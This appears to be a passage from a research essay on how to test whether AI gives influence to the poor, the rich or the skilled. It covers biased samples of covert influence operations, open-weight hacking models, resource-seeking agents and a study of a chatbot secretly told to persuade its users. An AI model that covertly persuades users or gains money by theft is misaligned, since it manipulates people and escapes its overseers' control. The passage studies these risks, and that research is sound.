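The first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the correlation between their effects on opinion and on behaviour was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, so opinion scores may still help somewhat to predict behaviour. Even so, a team that chose a model by its opinion scores might choose the wrong one for winning votes.

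A model's instructions can matter as much as the model. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) want researchers to be more open about their prompts and transcripts, and to combine short experiments with other methods. When they read transcripts from an experiment on conspiracy theories, they found that some people resisted the chatbot because they thought it was naive or gullible. A cleverer argument might not overcome that kind of resistance, which an average opinion score would not show.

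### Counting attempts as well as successes

One success by someone without money shows that such success is possible, but not how common it is. Suppose 1,000 poor groups and 20 rich ones use AI to try to change a local policy, and 10 of the poor groups and 5 of the rich ones succeed. A list of only the successes would make the poor groups look twice as effective, although 1% of them succeeded, compared with 25% of the rich groups.

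Researchers therefore need to list attempts before anyone knows the results. They could use election records, for example, to list every candidate for a state legislature who starts with less than $10,000, and keep those who lose on the list. They could then give a random half of the candidates a strong model and some training. If candidates decided for themselves, the best-organised would probably adopt AI first, and they might have done better than the others anyway.

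If the candidates with the model closed much of the gap with richer rivals, that would count against the capital view. It would not necessarily support the persuasion view, because the model might have helped by saving staff time rather than by changing minds. If the gap stayed the same, that would support the capital view. The researchers would have to look for hidden backers and trace money that arrived during the campaign, since a model that writes good fundraising appeals could make a poor candidate richer.

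### Why reported operations are a biased sample

Covert influence operations aren't registered in advance, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from reports by AI companies and social media platforms. These reports leave out operations that nobody detects, which may include some of the most skilful. They also leave out many failures, because an operator who gives up after a week without readers leaves little to find.

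The two gaps distort the apparent success rate in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 operations take place in a year and 50 succeed, a true rate of 5%:

| What investigators find | Successes found | Failures found | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of successes and 4% of failures, because success attracts attention | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| 2% of successes and 10% of failures, because skilled operators hide better | 1 | 95 | 1% |

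AI propaganda can therefore look alarming or useless even when the underlying facts are the same. A rise in reported cases is also ambiguous, because it may come from more operations or from better detection.

AI companies see only their own customers and choose which cases to publish, while social networks can see the accounts but often can't tell which model wrote the posts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that platforms have a mixed incentive to look for fake accounts, because those accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Some people who run fake campaigns may welcome exposure, since news of a campaign can spread as much distrust as the campaign itself.

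Researchers can estimate how many operations went undetected by comparing two independent searches. If one team finds 40 operations, another finds 30, and 6 are on both lists, the likely total is 40 × 30 ÷ 6, or 200. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same conspicuous operations. With a platform's permission, researchers could also plant harmless fake networks and measure what share of them its staff caught.

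Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, charities and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports. They also want platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic, promptly disclose when they flag an account as part of a coordinated fake campaign, and let approved researchers analyse data in ways that protect privacy. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a legal route to some unpublished data from the largest platforms. Better access would reduce the number of undetected operations, but the success rate would stay unknown unless someone also recorded the unremarkable failures.

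### When open-weight models catch up

If technical harm depends on access, damage should rise when an ability that a few companies controlled becomes available to anyone with the hardware. This happens when an open-weight model catches up with a closed one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag behind the best closed models at four months since January 2026, and at six to seven months for hacking. Researchers could choose an ability, find the date when an open-weight model matched the earlier closed one, and compare the damage before and after that date.

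A jump in successful attacks by small criminal groups would favour the technical-harm prediction, while a rise only among state-backed groups would favour the capital view. If obscure groups started winning votes or policy changes they had failed to win with weaker models, that would favour the persuasion view.

Hacking in the autumn of 2026 looks at first like a positive result. By mid-October the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of roughly March or April. Epoch AI found that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it partly blamed on cheap, capable open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency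 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

But the agency also blamed people who illegally resell access to models, so some attackers may not have needed to wait for an open model. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which suggests that AI had made attacks cheaper and faster rather than possible for the first time. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Both reports can be right because they measure different things. AI-assisted attacks also rise when criminals merely switch tools, so a good test would measure total damage.

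The dates are less exact than they look. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single figure for the gap doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes among the lag between releases, the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute, and the attacks that people carry out. Defenders also get the open model on the same day as attackers do, and may prevent some of the damage.

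Researchers also cannot withdraw a model to see whether the harm falls again, because publishing its parameters is irreversible (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They could instead track several abilities that open models match at different times. If each kind of harm rose soon after open models matched the related ability, a shared cause such as a war would be a less likely explanation.

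### Agents that start with nothing

On the capital view, a clever program with no resources should usually stay poor. Researchers could test this by starting 100 copies of an agent with no money, followers or accounts and another 100 with $10,000 and working accounts, then repeating the test with a weaker model. They would record the cost of computing as a debt, since somebody has to pay it.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an agent as self-supporting when its expected revenue at least covers what it spends on running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. If the stronger model regularly reached that point without starting money or accounts, the capital view would need serious revision. If only agents that started with money and accounts reached it, whichever model they ran on, the result would support the capital view. An agent that stole the money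 would support the technical-harm prediction, but researchers would have to stop it, so a safe test may understate what a criminal's agent could earn.

Experimenters should publish every run, because an average can mislead. If 99 agents lose $100 each and one makes $20,000 from a passing craze, the average profit is about $100, although almost every agent lost money. Curious people may also send an agent money because it is an experiment, as admirers did with Truth Terminal. Even an agent that earns enough to cover its costs depends on a host computer or on an account tied to somebody's identity. Whoever controls these can shut the agent down, however much money it has.

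A simulation avoids some of the danger. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a language model simulates the internet by inventing replies to the agent's searches. This is cheap and harmless, but it can't show whether real customers would pay.

### When an owner changes the instructions

A company that rewrites its chatbot's standing instructions changes what millions of existing users read. Researchers could survey the same users before and after such a change, or before and after the chatbot is sold, and do the same with users of rival chatbots. If support for a policy rose by 4 points among the affected users and 3 points among the others, the estimated effect would be 1 point.

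Researchers could test the two views by giving a stronger and a weaker model the same instructions and comparing how much each influences its users. Finding an effect from one model wouldn't be enough, because the owner has both a persuasive program and a large audience. If the stronger model influenced its users much more, that would support the persuasion view. If both influenced people equally and the total effect rose with the number of users, that would support the capital view. If neither influenced anyone, owning the channel would give less power than supporters of either view tend to assume.

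Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla came close to running this test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four ordinary weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 point and 21 points respectively.

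The hidden instructions rarely produced an argument, and the arguments they did produce did little to persuade the people who received them. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it do so, even after the team added features that steered people towards economics. Even among users who had at least one persuasive conversation because of the instructions, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a full conversation. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, since the team measured its effect straight afterwards, while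 many of the hidden remarks were days or weeks old by the time the team measured theirs.

This is the best evidence so far that control of a chatbot's instructions gives less control over its users than people fear. It does not rule out an effect that could decide a close vote. The 95% interval for the 1-point shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and detecting a half-point shift with the same design would take nearly 150,000 people. Small doses might also add up over years. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect such a build-up from partisan media. Velez and colleagues also deliberately wrote restrained instructions and didn't retrain the model to be more persuasive.

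It is hard for people outside the AI companies to measure how often users give a chatbot an opening to influence their politics. Bode and Groome describe research on Grok data and on conversations donated by ChatGPT users, in which 5% to 18% of queries were political. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude concerned politics, policy and social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. These figures are hard to compare because the products have different users, the categories differ, and people who donate their conversations may be unusual.

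The chatbot's effect would be harder to isolate after a real change of ownership or instructions than in the experiment. A company may update the model on the same day, and the news that prompted the change may also shift opinions. Users who dislike the new answers may leave, so those who remain will seem to agree with the chatbot more than before. In the experiment, even the restrained version made users somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

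Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, since hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers. An auditor who sent the same questions every day could tell when the answers changed, even if the chatbot's owner never announced a change. But the chatbot may answer a new account differently from one that a person has used for months, so auditors would also need volunteers to share their real conversations.
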